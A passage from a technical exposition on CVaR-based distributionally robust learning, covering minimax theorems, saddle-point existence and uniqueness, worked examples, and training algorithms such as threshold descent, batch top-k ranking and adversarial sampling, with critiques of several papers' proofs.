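The minimum is 7.22, at η = 4.44, where the two lines cross. Their slopes are −4 and 0.5, so mixing them in proportions 1/9 and 8/9 gives an average slope of zero. These are the worst proportions the adversary can choose for the learner, because the learner can't lower the weighted average by changing η.

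The value exceeds 5 because A and B share one threshold. The best threshold is η = 5 for A and η = 0 for B, and if each source could have its own, the larger of the two values would be only 5. That is the correct value when the adversary must choose a single source and can't mix. The risk measure of Munari and colleagues includes both cases. It takes the highest of several CVaRs, each with its own tail fraction and its own share of a firm's liabilities to cover. The adversary must choose one of these requirements but may mix the sources, so each requirement has its own threshold, shared by all the sources.

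The learner trains by choosing h, η and T to minimise T, subject to Fⱼ(h, η) ≤ T for every source j. This is a linear program if each source is a finite sample and the losses are linear in the learner's decision, as they are for a portfolio. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean and the adversary gains nothing by mixing sources, so the problem becomes group DRO with the sources as groups.

### Partly known mixtures

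Often only some of the sources are well known. Shyamalkumar and Wang (2026), in *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity*, treat returns as a mixture of a normal regime, which an investor can estimate well, and a stress regime with little data. They base a rough stress probability of 0.075 on three market crashes in forty years. The adversary may choose the stress probability q from an interval and replace the estimated stress distribution with any other within a Wasserstein distance r(q) of it. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Shyamalkumar and Wang reject using a single Wasserstein ball around the whole mixture because a ball large enough to contain all the same distributions would also contain many that look nothing like a mixture of the two regimes.

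Their investor minimises the average loss plus ρ times CVaR. For a fixed portfolio, threshold and q, the worst stress distribution raises the expected loss in that regime by

r(q) × (1 + ρ/α) × (the largest share of the portfolio in one asset)

The adversary has only the number q left to choose, and the learner's problem is convex in the portfolio and the threshold. Subgradient descent comes within a constant times 1/√T of the optimum after T steps. As r grows, the penalty on the largest holding dominates, and the best portfolio approaches an equal split across all assets.

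As with known sources, the proof swaps the order of the adversary's choice and the choice of threshold, but here it uses Sion's minimax theorem. The theorem requires the set of distributions to be convex, which the proof does not show. The set is convex if q × r(q) is a concave function of q, as when r is constant. If the set is not convex, the formula gives the worst case over its convex hull, which is still a valid upper bound but may be more cautious than the investor intended.

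Shyamalkumar and Wang tested the method on simulated returns for ten assets, with a true stress probability of 3 per cent, α = 0.05 and ρ = 10. They fitted robust portfolios to 100 samples of 1,000 returns each and compared them with portfolios that minimised the same objective on the raw sample. The robust portfolios often did better on new data when the radius was not too large. The new data came from the same distribution as the training samples, so the gain reflects less overfitting to the stress cases, of which each sample had about thirty. They did not test the portfolios on data where the proportions had changed after training.

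## When a saddle point exists, and when it is unique

The results on mixtures of sources depended on swapping the order in which the adversary chose a distribution and the learner chose a threshold. The same swap works in the full game, where the learner also chooses the model, if the loss is convex in the model. Under mild further conditions, the game then has a saddle point, and ordinary training on reweighted data could produce the robust model. Both conclusions can fail for classifiers scored by their errors and for neural networks.

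### Two orders of play

A player who moves second knows what the other player has chosen, which can only help. Therefore

sup over w of inf over (h, η) of R(h, η, w) ≤ inf over (h, η) of sup over w of R(h, η, w)

The left side is the max-min value, where the adversary commits first. The right side is the min-max value, where the learner commits first, and it equals the lowest CVaR that any model can reach or approach. Minimax equality means the two values are the same, so the order of play doesn't affect the value.

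A saddle point is a choice (h*, η*) by the learner and a choice w* by the adversary such that, for every alternative (h, η) and w,

R(h*, η*, w) ≤ R(h*, η*, w*) ≤ R(h, η, w*)

At a saddle point, the adversary can't raise R by changing the weights alone, and the learner can't lower it by changing the model and threshold alone. This is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. It exists exactly when minimax equality holds and each player has a choice that reaches the common value instead of only approaching it.

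John von Neumann proved minimax equality in 1928 for players who randomise over finitely many options. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, extended it to a much wider class of games. Applied to R, his theorem gives minimax equality under these conditions:

- Both players choose from convex sets, and at least one of the sets is compact. For lists of finitely many numbers, compact means closed and bounded.
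- For each w, R is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in the learner's choice.
- For each choice by the learner, R is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in w.

A function is quasi-convex if, for every c, the points where its value is at most c form a convex set. Every convex function is quasi-convex. A function is quasi-concave if its negative is quasi-convex. At a jump, a lower semicontinuous function takes the lower value and an upper semicontinuous function takes the higher one.

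Sion gave an example in which there is no saddle point only because the condition on jumps fails. Each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The minimiser's loss is 0 for playing 0 against a number below one half, or for playing 1 against a number of one half or more, and it is 1 otherwise. A minimiser who moves second can always keep the loss at 0, but one who moves first can always be made to lose 1, so no saddle point exists. Both sets are convex and compact, and the loss is quasiconvex in the minimiser's number and quasiconcave in the maximiser's. The condition on jumps fails because, when the minimiser plays 1, the loss drops from 1 to 0 at one half and takes the lower value there.

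### Checking the conditions for CVaR

The convexity conditions hold if each example's loss is convex in the model's parameters and the allowed parameters form a convex set, such as a ball. As already described, R is linear in w apart from a constant, the weightings form a convex set, and convex losses make R jointly convex in the parameters and η. If the losses are bounded and continuous in the parameters, the conditions on jumps hold too.

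With n training examples, a weighting is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, so the set of weightings is a closed and bounded cube, which is compact. With a continuous data distribution, a weighting is a function, and even a closed and bounded set of functions need not be compact. The appendix of *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* infers compactness from the weights lying between 0 and 1, which is not enough. Suppose each case is a number x drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and let the weighting wₖ equal the k-th binary digit of x. Any two of these weightings disagree on half of the cases, so no subsequence converges in the ordinary sense.

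Weak-star convergence, a weaker notion of convergence, solves the problem. In this sense, wₖ approaches w if E[wₖg] approaches E[wg] for every function g whose absolute value has a finite average. The binary digits approach the constant one half, because later digits divide every interval more and more evenly between 0 and 1. By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, the functions with values from 0 to 1 form a compact set under weak-star convergence. R depends on w only through E[w(ℓ − η)], so it is also continuous in w under this convergence if the loss has a finite average. Compactness and continuity in this weaker sense are strong enough for Sion's theorem.

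The threshold η ranges over the real line, which isn't compact. This doesn't affect minimax equality, since one compact set is enough for that, but it could leave the learner without a best choice. Unbounded model parameters can cause the same problem. If the loss on every example is log(1 + e^(−θ)) and θ has no upper limit, the min-max and max-min values are both 0, but no θ has a loss of 0, so there is no saddle point. Restricting the parameters to a closed and bounded set prevents this.

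When losses lie between 0 and M and α is below 1, the learner can restrict the threshold η to the interval from 0 to M without raising the minimum. If η is below 0, every loss exceeds it, and the threshold formula becomes η + (E[ℓ] − η)/α. Its slope in η is 1 − 1/α, which is negative, so raising η to 0 reduces its value. If η is above M, no loss exceeds it and the formula equals η, so lowering η to M also reduces its value.

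Confining η to this interval doesn't change the value of the game, but it can add saddle points at the ends. In the earlier example, the classifier errs on 10 per cent of examples and α = 0.2. If the adversary gives weight 1 to the errors and 0 to everything else, the weights average only 0.1, which is less than α. With η unconstrained, the learner would lower it without limit, but on the interval from 0 to 1 its best choice is η = 0. The confined game therefore has a saddle point whose weights don't correspond to a distribution, although its value is still the correct CVaR of 0.5.

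### Three equilibrium conditions

For fixed weights, R = (1/α)E[wℓ(h)] + η(1 − E[w]/α), so the learner can choose the model and the threshold separately. With a free threshold, (h, η, w) is a saddle point exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The weight w is 1 where the loss exceeds η and 0 where it is below η.
2. The weights average α.
3. The model h minimises E[wℓ(h)] over all allowed models.

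Condition 1 makes w a best reply. Condition 2 means that the learner can't gain by moving the threshold, and condition 3 means that it can't gain by changing the model. Dividing the weights by α gives the worst-case distribution Q*, so condition 3 also means that h has the lowest average loss under Q*. A robust model is thus an ordinary ERM solution for data distributed according to Q*. A learner that knew Q* could train on it directly instead of solving the game, provided that training on Q* had only one solution.

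Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, proved a theorem of this kind for general convex sets of distributions. Their learner can use any rule for predicting a label from an input, including a randomised one, so the set of rules is convex. They define the conditional entropy of a distribution as the lowest average loss any rule achieves on it. For squared loss, this is the variance that remains in the label once the input is known. The worst-case distribution is the one with the highest conditional entropy, and some robust rule is optimal for that distribution. This version of the theorem assumes a bounded loss, finitely many inputs and labels, and closed sets.

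A stronger version guarantees that every optimal rule for the worst-case distribution is robust, but it requires optimal rules to vary continuously with the distribution. Farnia and Tse note that this condition fails for the 0–1 loss, which counts classification errors. A learner who trains a classifier on the worst-case distribution may therefore find a rule that is optimal for that distribution but not robust.

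### A worked equilibrium

Suppose 90 per cent of the values in a dataset are 0 and 10 per cent are 10. A learner must predict them all with one constant θ, under squared loss. ERM gives the mean, θ = 1. At α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the share of tens from 0.1 to at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

If the adversary moves first and chooses a share q of tens, the learner's best reply is to predict the mean, 10q. The remaining loss is the variance, 100q(1 − q). The adversary can choose any q from 0 to 0.5, and the variance is highest at q = 0.5, where it is 25. The learner then predicts θ = 5.

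The learner gets the same value when it moves first. For θ below 5, the tens have the higher loss, so the worst fifth of cases is half tens and half zeros. CVaR is then half of (10 − θ)² plus half of θ², or 25 + (θ − 5)². For θ above 5, the worst fifth is all zeros and CVaR is θ².

| θ | Loss on zeros | Loss on tens | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 41 |
| 3 | 9 | 49 | 29 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
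| 7 | 49 | 9 | 49 |

The minimum is 25, at θ = 5, where every case has the same loss and the best threshold is η = 25. The adversary gives weight 1 to the tens and 1/9 to the zeros. All losses equal the threshold, so these weights are a best reply. They average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, as condition 2 requires. The weighted data are half zeros and half tens, so their mean is 5 and condition 3 holds.

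The adversary's weights can be a best reply to the learner without forming a saddle point. With θ = 5 and η = 25, R is 25 for every choice of weights, so giving every case a weight of 0.2 is a best reply. But equal weights leave the distribution of the data unchanged, and the learner would move to θ = 1. The learner stays at θ = 5 and η = 25 only if the tens have weight 1 and the weights on the zeros average 1/9.

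For α between 0.2 and 1, the adversary raises the share of tens as far as the cap allows, and the robust prediction is 1/α, which is 1 at α = 1 and 2.5 at α = 0.4. Below α = 0.2, the cap lets tens make up more than half of the data, but the variance is highest when they make up exactly half, so the prediction stays at 5. For α below 1, the robust prediction has a higher average loss on the original data than the ERM prediction.

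### Two classifiers without a saddle point

A saddle point may not exist when the learner's set of classifiers isn't convex, because Sion's theorem doesn't apply. For example, a learner might have only two classifiers, A and B, which is not a convex set. There are two equally likely examples, and A errs only on example 1 while B errs only on example 2. At α = 0.5, the cap on each example's probability is 1, so the adversary can put all the probability on one example. If the learner commits first, the adversary puts it all on the example that the chosen classifier gets wrong, so the min-max loss is 1. If the adversary commits first, the learner picks the classifier that errs on the less likely example. The adversary therefore does best by splitting the probability equally, which makes the max-min loss 0.5. Because the two values differ, there is no saddle point.

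This gap is an instance of a wider problem with classification errors, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, analysed. If a deterministic classifier has error rate e, its errors fill the tail up to a share α, so

CVaR = min{1, e/α}

CVaR never falls as the error rate e rises, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR. If some classifier has an error rate below α, ERM and CVaR select exactly the same classifiers; otherwise, CVaR is 1 for all of them. Zhai and colleagues call this "a very pessimistic result", because no deterministic classifier can beat ERM at minimizing CVaR. The result applies to the 0–1 loss, which researchers usually use to judge classifiers. Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, and CVaR and ERM can then produce different models.

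### Randomising the learner

The learner can close the gap by choosing between A and B at random. If it uses A with probability λ, the expected loss is λ on example 1 and 1 − λ on example 2. The adversary puts all its weight on the example with the larger loss, so the learner's best choice is λ = 0.5, which gives a value of 0.5. Equal weights on the examples and an equal mixture of the classifiers form a saddle point. This saddle point also illustrates the weakness of the theorem for the 0–1 loss, because A, B and every mixture of them are optimal on equally weighted examples, but only the equal mixture is robust.

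Randomising helps only if the adversary chooses its weights before it knows which classifier the learner has drawn. An adversary who saw the draw would still cause a loss of 1 every time. Zhai and colleagues introduce the CVaR of a randomised classifier as the expected CVaR of its draws, which would also give 1. But their formula for ensembles, their proofs and their examples all average the losses over the draws before taking the worst weighting, and randomising does help under that definition.

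In one of these examples, five classifiers each have 90 per cent accuracy, and at least four of the five are right on every data point. At α = 0.1, each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1. A random choice among the five errs with probability one fifth on half of the data points and never on the rest. Its average error is still 10 per cent, but its CVaR is only 0.2. The paper also proves that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error. This is because an adversary can multiply the average error by at most 1/α, and a deterministic classifier's CVaR is already 1/α times its average error, up to a maximum of 1.

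For a fixed list of classifiers, finding the best probabilities is a linear program, and its dual is the adversary's choice of capped weights. Zhai and colleagues use the fact that the two programs have equal values to connect CVaR with boosting, a family of methods that train a series of models on changing weights. If, for any weighting of the examples, a training procedure can find a classifier with a weighted error of at most g, then the max-min value is at most g. By minimax equality, the min-max value for a randomised learner is also at most g, so some mixture of classifiers has a CVaR of at most g. The paper proves that boosting gets within δ of this bound on the training data with a number of classifiers proportional to log(n)/δ².

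Their algorithm gives more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, trains the next classifier on the reweighted data, and finally solves the linear program on validation data. They tested it on COMPAS, a tabular dataset on re-offending, and on three image datasets (CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). At small α, the ensemble's CVaR on test data was much lower than that of a single ERM model. At large α, the linear program put almost all of the probability on the first model, an ERM model, so the ensemble's CVaR was nearly the same as ERM's. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ensemble's average error was mostly between those of ERM and an equal mixture of the boosted models.

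The guarantee would require more than 500 classifiers to get within 0.1 on 50,000 examples, but in the experiments improvement slowed after about 30. Training about 30 classifiers took only three to six times as long as ERM, because each started from a partly trained network.

These results show that mixing beats a single model, but not that choosing a model at random is the best way to use several. In the five-classifier example, a majority vote is right on every example, so its CVaR is 0. The vote is deterministic, but this doesn't contradict the result about ERM, which compares only classifiers within a fixed set that need not contain the vote. The experiments compared the ensemble with a single ERM model and with other random mixtures, but not with a vote over the same classifiers.

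Zhai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical problem with random decisions, which is that an applicant refused a credit card by a randomised classifier can reapply until a different draw approves the application. They add that the ensembles improve performance on the tail by lowering accuracy on the majority, which is unavoidable if average accuracy doesn't rise.

With a convex loss and a convex set of models, the learner can use an averaged model instead of drawing one at random, because the averaged model's loss on every example is at most the average of the separate models' losses.

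### How many equilibria there are

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* claims both existence and uniqueness for a game in which the adversary plays a mixed strategy δ over weightings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of δ from a fixed prior, which measures how far δ departs from that prior, can be at most γ. Lemma 5.3 states that the game has a unique solution (h*, η*, δ*), which is also its Nash equilibrium, if the loss lies between 0 and M and is strictly convex, meaning that the average of two different models always has a lower loss than the average of their losses.

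The proof invokes a "negative entropy regularizer", a term that penalises mixed strategies far from uniform, but the objective in the lemma contains no such term. The regulariser is part of the algorithm that updates the adversary's strategy. A later proof uses Weierstrass's theorem to justify uniqueness, but the theorem guarantees only that a continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum and maximum, not that either occurs at only one point.

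The equilibrium need not be unique even when the loss is strictly convex in θ, as the constant-prediction example with squared loss shows. Suppose there are ten examples, nine with value 0 and one with value 10. The equilibrium above gives each zero a weight of 1/9. Giving one zero a weight of 1 and the other eight a weight of 0 produces a second equilibrium, because the weights still average 0.2, the weighted mean is still 5, and all losses still equal the threshold.

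The claim still fails with the divergence limit, because the lemma sets no condition on γ. Let the prior be uniform over the 1,024 ways of giving each of the ten examples a weight of 0 or 1, and let γ = ln 1,024, about 6.93. No distribution over these weightings diverges from the prior by more than γ, so the limit excludes none of them and the adversary can reach every average weighting in the cube. Mixed strategies are another source of non-uniqueness, because different mixtures can give the same average weights. With two examples, tossing a fair coin to choose both or neither gives each an average weight of 1/2, and so does tossing one to choose only the first or only the second.

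The threshold can vary too. Suppose the values are −2, 0, 0 and 2, and α = 0.5. The best constant is θ = 0, with losses of 4, 0, 0 and 4. Exactly half of the losses exceed any threshold from 0 up to 4, so every η from 0 to 4 gives the lowest CVaR, which is 4. The weights are unique, at 1 for the outer values and 0 for the zeros. In the constant-prediction example with zeros and tens, the threshold is unique and the weights can vary.

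Adding an entropy term to the adversary's payoff would make the payoff strictly concave in δ, so the adversary would have only one optimal mixed strategy. But the equilibrium of the changed game need not minimise CVaR.

The model is still unique if the loss on every example is strictly convex in the parameters. In a zero-sum game, any optimal choice by one player forms a saddle point with any optimal choice by the other. If there were two robust models, both would therefore satisfy condition 3 with the same equilibrium weights. Those weights are nonnegative and average α, so some are positive, which makes the weighted loss strictly convex. A strictly convex function can't have two minimisers, so the two models must be the same.

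Strict convexity on every example is a strong condition that even linear regression can violate. Consider a prediction ax₁ + bx₂ under squared loss, with α = 0.5 and four examples. Two have inputs (1, 0) and labels 10 and −10, and two have inputs (0, 1) and label 0. The losses are (a − 10)², (a + 10)² and, twice, b². ERM gives a = 0 and b = 0. Minimizing CVaR also gives a = 0, which makes the first two losses 100, but any b from −10 to 10 gives the same CVaR of 100 because b affects only the easy examples, which receive no weight. Adding a small penalty λ(a² + b²) to every loss makes the solution unique, with b = 0.

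### Neural networks

A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so Sion's theorem doesn't apply to the game as a whole. The threshold formula still gives the right CVaR, since it holds for any fixed model. But the robust model may not minimize the expected loss under the worst-case distribution.

A saddle point can fail to exist even with a single parameter. Let θ range from −1 to 1, and let two equally likely examples have losses of 2 + θ − θ²/2 and 2 − θ − θ²/2. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the larger of the two, 2 + |θ| − θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0 with a value of 2. The slope of the weighted average loss is zero at θ = 0 only when the weights are equal. But that average is 2 − θ²/2, which is highest at θ = 0, so training on the equally weighted data would push θ away from the robust solution, to −1 or 1, where the average is 1.5. The min-max value is 2 and the max-min value is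 1.5, so there is no saddle point.

For a finite training set and losses that are smooth in the parameters, a weaker condition still holds. At any local minimum of CVaR inside the allowed range, some set of worst-case weights makes the gradient of the weighted loss zero. The robust network is therefore a stationary point of ordinary training on a worst-case distribution. Sometimes it is also a local minimum of that weighted loss, which puts the two players in a local equilibrium where the learner can't gain by small changes. There may be several such equilibria, and a training run may not find the best one. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* uses neural networks for both players, so the objective is no longer concave for the adversary either, and the paper states that it can have multiple local equilibria. Lemma 5.3 assumes a convex loss, so it doesn't cover those networks.

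In the extreme case of a network large enough to fit every training example perfectly, all losses are 0, the best threshold is 0, and any weights that average α form an equilibrium with the network and threshold. ERM and CVaR then have the same minimum on the training data. Zhai and colleagues credit earlier work on flexible classifiers with identifying this difficulty.

Randomising over networks restores minimax equality in principle. If the parameter set is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous, the probability distributions over parameters form a compact convex set, and the expected loss is linear in the distribution. In the one-parameter problem, a fair coin toss between θ = −1 and θ = 1 gives each example an expected loss of 1.5, which equals the max-min value.

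## Solving the game from data

A learner with a finite training set can play the game exactly. At each step it computes the loss on all n examples, finds the worst fraction α, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower their average loss. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) estimate that this takes about n/ε² gradient evaluations to come within ε of the lowest CVaR when the loss is convex. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters from one example or a small batch at a time, needs only about 1/ε² evaluations to come within ε of the lowest average loss, however large the dataset is.

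SGD does not apply directly because whether an example belongs to the tail depends on all the other losses. A learner can estimate the tail threshold during training, rank only the examples in a small batch, or let an adversary learn which examples to draw.

### Threshold descent

By the threshold formula, CVaR is the minimum over η of the average of η + (1/α)(ℓ − η)₊. Because this is an ordinary average, SGD can minimise it over the parameters θ and the threshold η together. Kalogerias (2021), in *Noisy Linear Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for CV@R Statistical Learning*, gives the updates the learner makes after drawing an example, with step size β for the model and γ for the threshold.

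- If the loss is above η, it changes θ to θ − (β/α)∇ℓ(θ) and raises η by γ(1/α − 1).
- Otherwise, it leaves θ alone and lowers η by γ.

Here ∇ℓ(θ) is the gradient of the loss on that example. The increases and decreases in η cancel out when a fraction α of the examples have losses above η, which is the condition for an optimal threshold.

Take the earlier dataset in which 90 per cent of the values are 0 and 10 per cent are 10, with one constant prediction θ, squared loss and α = 0.2. Start from the ERM solution θ = 1 with η = 1, and let β = 0.01 and γ = 1. Suppose the first example drawn is a 10. Its loss is 81 and its gradient is 2(1 − 10) = −18, so θ rises by 0.01 × 5 × 18 = 0.9. An ordinary SGD step would have raised it by 0.18. The threshold rises by 5 − 1 = 4. If the next three examples are zeros, training continues like this:

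| Value drawn | Loss | Threshold before | New θ | New η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 1 | 1.90 | 5 |
| 0 | 3.61 | 5 | 1.90 | 4 |
| 0 | 3.61 | 4 | 1.90 | 3 |
| 0 | 3.61 | 3 | 1.71 | 7 |

The first two zeros do not change θ because their loss does not exceed the threshold η. By the third zero, η has fallen below the loss, so θ moves back towards 0. The robust solution is θ = 5 with η = 25.

For convex losses between 0 and 1, Soma and Yoshida proved a guarantee for a single pass through n fresh examples. Let G be an upper limit on the size of the gradients and D the largest distance between two allowed parameter settings. The average of all the parameter settings visited then has an expected CVaR within

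G_α √(D² + 1)/√n, where G_α = max{√(G² + (1 − α)²)/α, 1}

of the lowest possible. This bound concerns new data and not only the training sample. With G = D = 1, getting it down to 0.1 takes 200 examples at α = 1 but about 4 million at α = 0.01. Both the algorithm and the proof treat every step as if it could be 1/α times the normal size, and squaring that factor makes the required number of examples grow as 1/α².

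Strong convexity normally speeds up SGD, but the objective may no longer be strongly convex once η is added, because the threshold formula has flat stretches. Kalogerias showed that SGD can still converge faster if the average loss over the examples above the threshold has a large gradient whenever it is far above its minimum. Every smooth, strongly convex loss satisfies this condition, and so do some non-convex losses. With constant step sizes, the error then shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on the step sizes.

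Deep networks have been harder to train this way. At a correct threshold, only about a fraction α of the examples in a uniformly drawn batch provide useful gradients, and each of these is multiplied by 1/α. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, found that this often caused numerical overflow unless they used much smaller learning rates. In one comparison, ordinary training reached 85 per cent training accuracy after 9 passes through the data, while threshold descent never exceeded 70 per cent.

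### The worst part of each batch

A simpler method drops the running threshold. The learner draws a batch of m examples, computes the CVaR of their losses, and takes a gradient step to reduce it. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, it averages the gradients of only the five examples with the largest losses.

The same idea developed separately under the name "average top-k loss". In *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017), Fan, Lyu and colleagues trained models to minimise the average of the k largest losses in the whole training set. Curi and colleagues point out that this equals CVaR at α = k/n, which Fan, Lyu and colleagues do not mention. The survey *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022) justifies the averaging by noting that the k-th largest loss is not convex, but the average of the top k is a convex upper bound on it. According to Levy and colleagues, the 2017 work used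 threshold descent, and Kawaguchi and Lu later proposed training on the k highest losses in each batch, again without relating the method to CVaR.

Ranking within a batch introduces a bias. Suppose a classifier errs on 10 per cent of examples and α = 0.1, so the true CVaR of its 0–1 loss is 1. The expected CVaR of a batch is lower:

| Batch size m | Places in the tail, αm | Expected batch CVaR |
|---|---|---|
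| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.96 |

In a batch of ten, the tail is the single worst example, and 35 per cent of such batches contain no error. In a batch of one, the only example is always the worst, so the method becomes ERM for every α. The CVaR of m examples equals the largest loss for every α up to 1/m, so with batches of 64, every α below about 0.016 gives the same training run.

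The bias is never upwards. True CVaR uses one threshold for all the data, whereas each batch uses the threshold that minimises the formula on its own examples, which can only lower the average. Levy and colleagues proved that for losses between 0 and B, the shortfall is at most a constant times

B × min{1, 1/√(αm)}

and that two-valued losses like the ones in the table can reach this order. Going from 10 places in the tail to 100 reduces the shortfall from 0.12 to 0.04, about a factor of √10. If the quantiles of the loss change smoothly around VaR, the shortfall is at most of order 1/m, with no dependence on α. Cross-entropy losses usually vary more smoothly than classification errors, which may be why the bias was negligible even at m = 10 when Levy and colleagues trained linear models on digit images and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their sampling methods needed between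 9 and 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than full passes through the data.

They also found a way to get the accuracy of a large batch with fewer gradient evaluations on average. The learner usually takes a small batch and occasionally a much larger one. When it takes a large batch, it subtracts the average of the gradients on the two halves from the gradient on the whole batch, then divides by the probability of drawing a batch of that size to get a correction. On average, the corrections add up to the difference between small-batch and large-batch gradients. The number of gradient evaluations then grows as 1/(αε²), up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/(α²ε²) for the standard analysis of threshold descent, a factor of 100 at α = 0.01. In the experiments, however, the corrections were so noisy that plain mini-batches with a well-chosen batch size and learning rate did better.

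### A sampler against the learner

Threshold descent and mini-batch ranking both draw examples uniformly and then discard most of them. Curi and colleagues instead let the adversary choose which examples the learner trains on. Their sampler keeps a positive score vᵢ for each training example. It picks a subset of k examples, where k is αn rounded down, with probability proportional to the product of their scores. It then draws one member of the subset uniformly at random, so no example can have a probability qᵢ above 1/k, which is the CVaR cap when αn is a whole number.

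Each round has three steps.

1. The sampler draws example i with probability qᵢ.
2. The learner takes an ordinary SGD step on that example, with no factor of 1/α.
3. The sampler multiplies vᵢ by exp(s × ℓᵢ/qᵢ), where s is its step size, and leaves the other scores unchanged.

This kind of update is called multiplicative weights. Dividing by qᵢ corrects for sampling some examples more often than others, so each example's estimated loss is correct on average.

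With four examples and k = 2, all scores start at 1 and every example has probability 1/4. Suppose the sampler draws example 3, whose loss is 1, and s is set so that its score doubles. The three pairs that contain example 3 now have a product of 2, and the other three a product of 1. Example 3 is therefore in the chosen pair with probability 6/9, so its q is 1/3, while each of the other examples has a q of 2/9. Further large losses would push example 3's q towards 1/2 but never past it.

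Computing these probabilities exactly is slow and numerically unstable for large datasets. Curi and colleagues approximate them by having each example enter the subset independently, with the expected subset size set to k. A tree of partial sums then lets the sampler draw an example in time proportional to log n.

#### Why low regret leads to an equilibrium

Write J(θ, q) for the average loss of model θ under the probabilities q. After T rounds, the sampler's regret is the extra loss that it could have caused in total by playing the best fixed q from the start, with the learner's choices unchanged. The learner's regret is the loss that it could have avoided by playing the best fixed θ. If S and L are the two regrets, then

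max over q of (1/T)Σ J(θₜ, q) − min over θ of (1/T)Σ J(θ, qₜ) = (S + L)/T

because the loss that the players actually incurred appears in both regrets and cancels out. Let θ̄ and q̄ be the averages of the players' choices. Since J is linear in q, the second average equals J(θ, q̄). If the loss is convex, J(θ̄, q) is at most the first average. Therefore

max over q of J(θ̄, q) − min over θ of J(θ, q̄) ≤ (S + L)/T

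The first term is the CVaR of θ̄ on the training data. The second can't exceed the lowest CVaR of any model, since committing first never helps the adversary. So the averaged model's CVaR is within (S + L)/T of the lowest. Neither player can gain more than this by deviating from the averages, so the averages are an approximate saddle point. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the gap goes to zero.

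The proof does not cover the last model in the run. Each player keeps reacting to the other, so the individual choices may circle the equilibrium while their averages approach it.

For losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues' sampler has regret of order √(Tn log n), and SGD on a convex loss has regret of order √T, so the bound on the gap is of order √(n log n/T). Ignoring constants, reducing the bound to 0.1 with 10,000 examples takes about 9 million draws, or 920 times the size of the dataset. Levy and colleagues note that this worst-case guarantee is about as weak as that of full-batch training, although the method does better in practice.

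#### A lower CVaR is not always a better model

Curi and colleagues ran experiments with logistic regression, a linear classifier that predicts probabilities, at α = 0.01. The test results on Adult, a dataset of census records, were as follows.

| Training method | Accuracy | CVaR of the loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.85 | 3.13 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial sampler | 0.85 | 1.95 | 0.37 |
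| Threshold descent | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

A model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a logistic loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every example, and threshold descent came close to that model. Its accuracy was poor, but it reached by far the lowest CVaR of the three methods. The sampler's higher accuracy therefore can't come from solving the game more exactly. The sampler stopped at a compromise between ERM and the CVaR solution, partly because Curi and colleagues chose each method's settings by validation accuracy. Results on six regression datasets at the same α fit this reading, as the sampler and threshold descent reached similar CVaRs there, mostly well below that of ERM.

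### What neural networks lose

The regret argument uses convexity only to replace the average loss of many models with the loss of one averaged model. The guarantee for threshold descent depends on the same step. Without convexity, a network with averaged parameters can have a higher loss than the average loss of the original networks. In the one-parameter problem from the discussion of saddle points, alternating between θ = −1 and θ = 1 gives each example an average loss of 1.5, but the averaged parameter, 0, gives each a loss of 2.

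For non-convex losses, Curi and colleagues assume that in each round the learner can find a model that nearly minimises the loss under the sampler's average probabilities so far. Finding even a near-minimiser is computationally intractable in general, and in practice SGD is used instead. Their algorithm returns one of its models at random, and they state in a corollary that the returned model's expected CVaR is close to the lowest possible.

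The proof doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that the models' average loss is low under any fixed weighting. But it then applies this result to the worst weighting for the drawn model, and that weighting depends on the draw. For example, suppose α = 0.5 and the learner can choose the earlier classifiers A and B, each wrong on a different one of two examples, or a model C with a loss of 0.5 on both. Model C has a CVaR of 0.5 and forms a saddle point with equal weights. But whenever the sampler's average probabilities are even slightly unequal, A or B has a weighted loss below 0.5, so the learner picks that model. A model drawn from the run is therefore almost always A or B, each of which has a CVaR of 1.

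The regret argument does prove that the random mixture of models performs well against an adversary who can't see which model is drawn. As with the ensembles of Zhai and colleagues, using that guarantee requires keeping many networks and choosing one at random for each prediction. The guarantee doesn't apply if only the last network, or any other single one, is deployed.

For smooth non-convex losses, Soma and Yoshida bound the gap between performance in training and on new data. The bound does not show that training finds a model with a low CVaR. Its slowest term shrinks as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes 64 times as many.

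The evidence for neural networks is therefore mostly experimental. On the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the sampler of Curi and colleagues matched ERM's accuracy and had a lower CVaR. It reached 85 per cent training accuracy after 7 passes, two fewer than ERM. Threshold descent had a lower CVaR on CIFAR-10, and its predictions were again nearly uniform.

### How many examples the tail contains

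Even a perfect solution of the game on the training data may do badly on new data, because only about αn of the n training examples provide information about the size of the tail losses. With 10,000 training examples and α = 0.01, only about 100 do.

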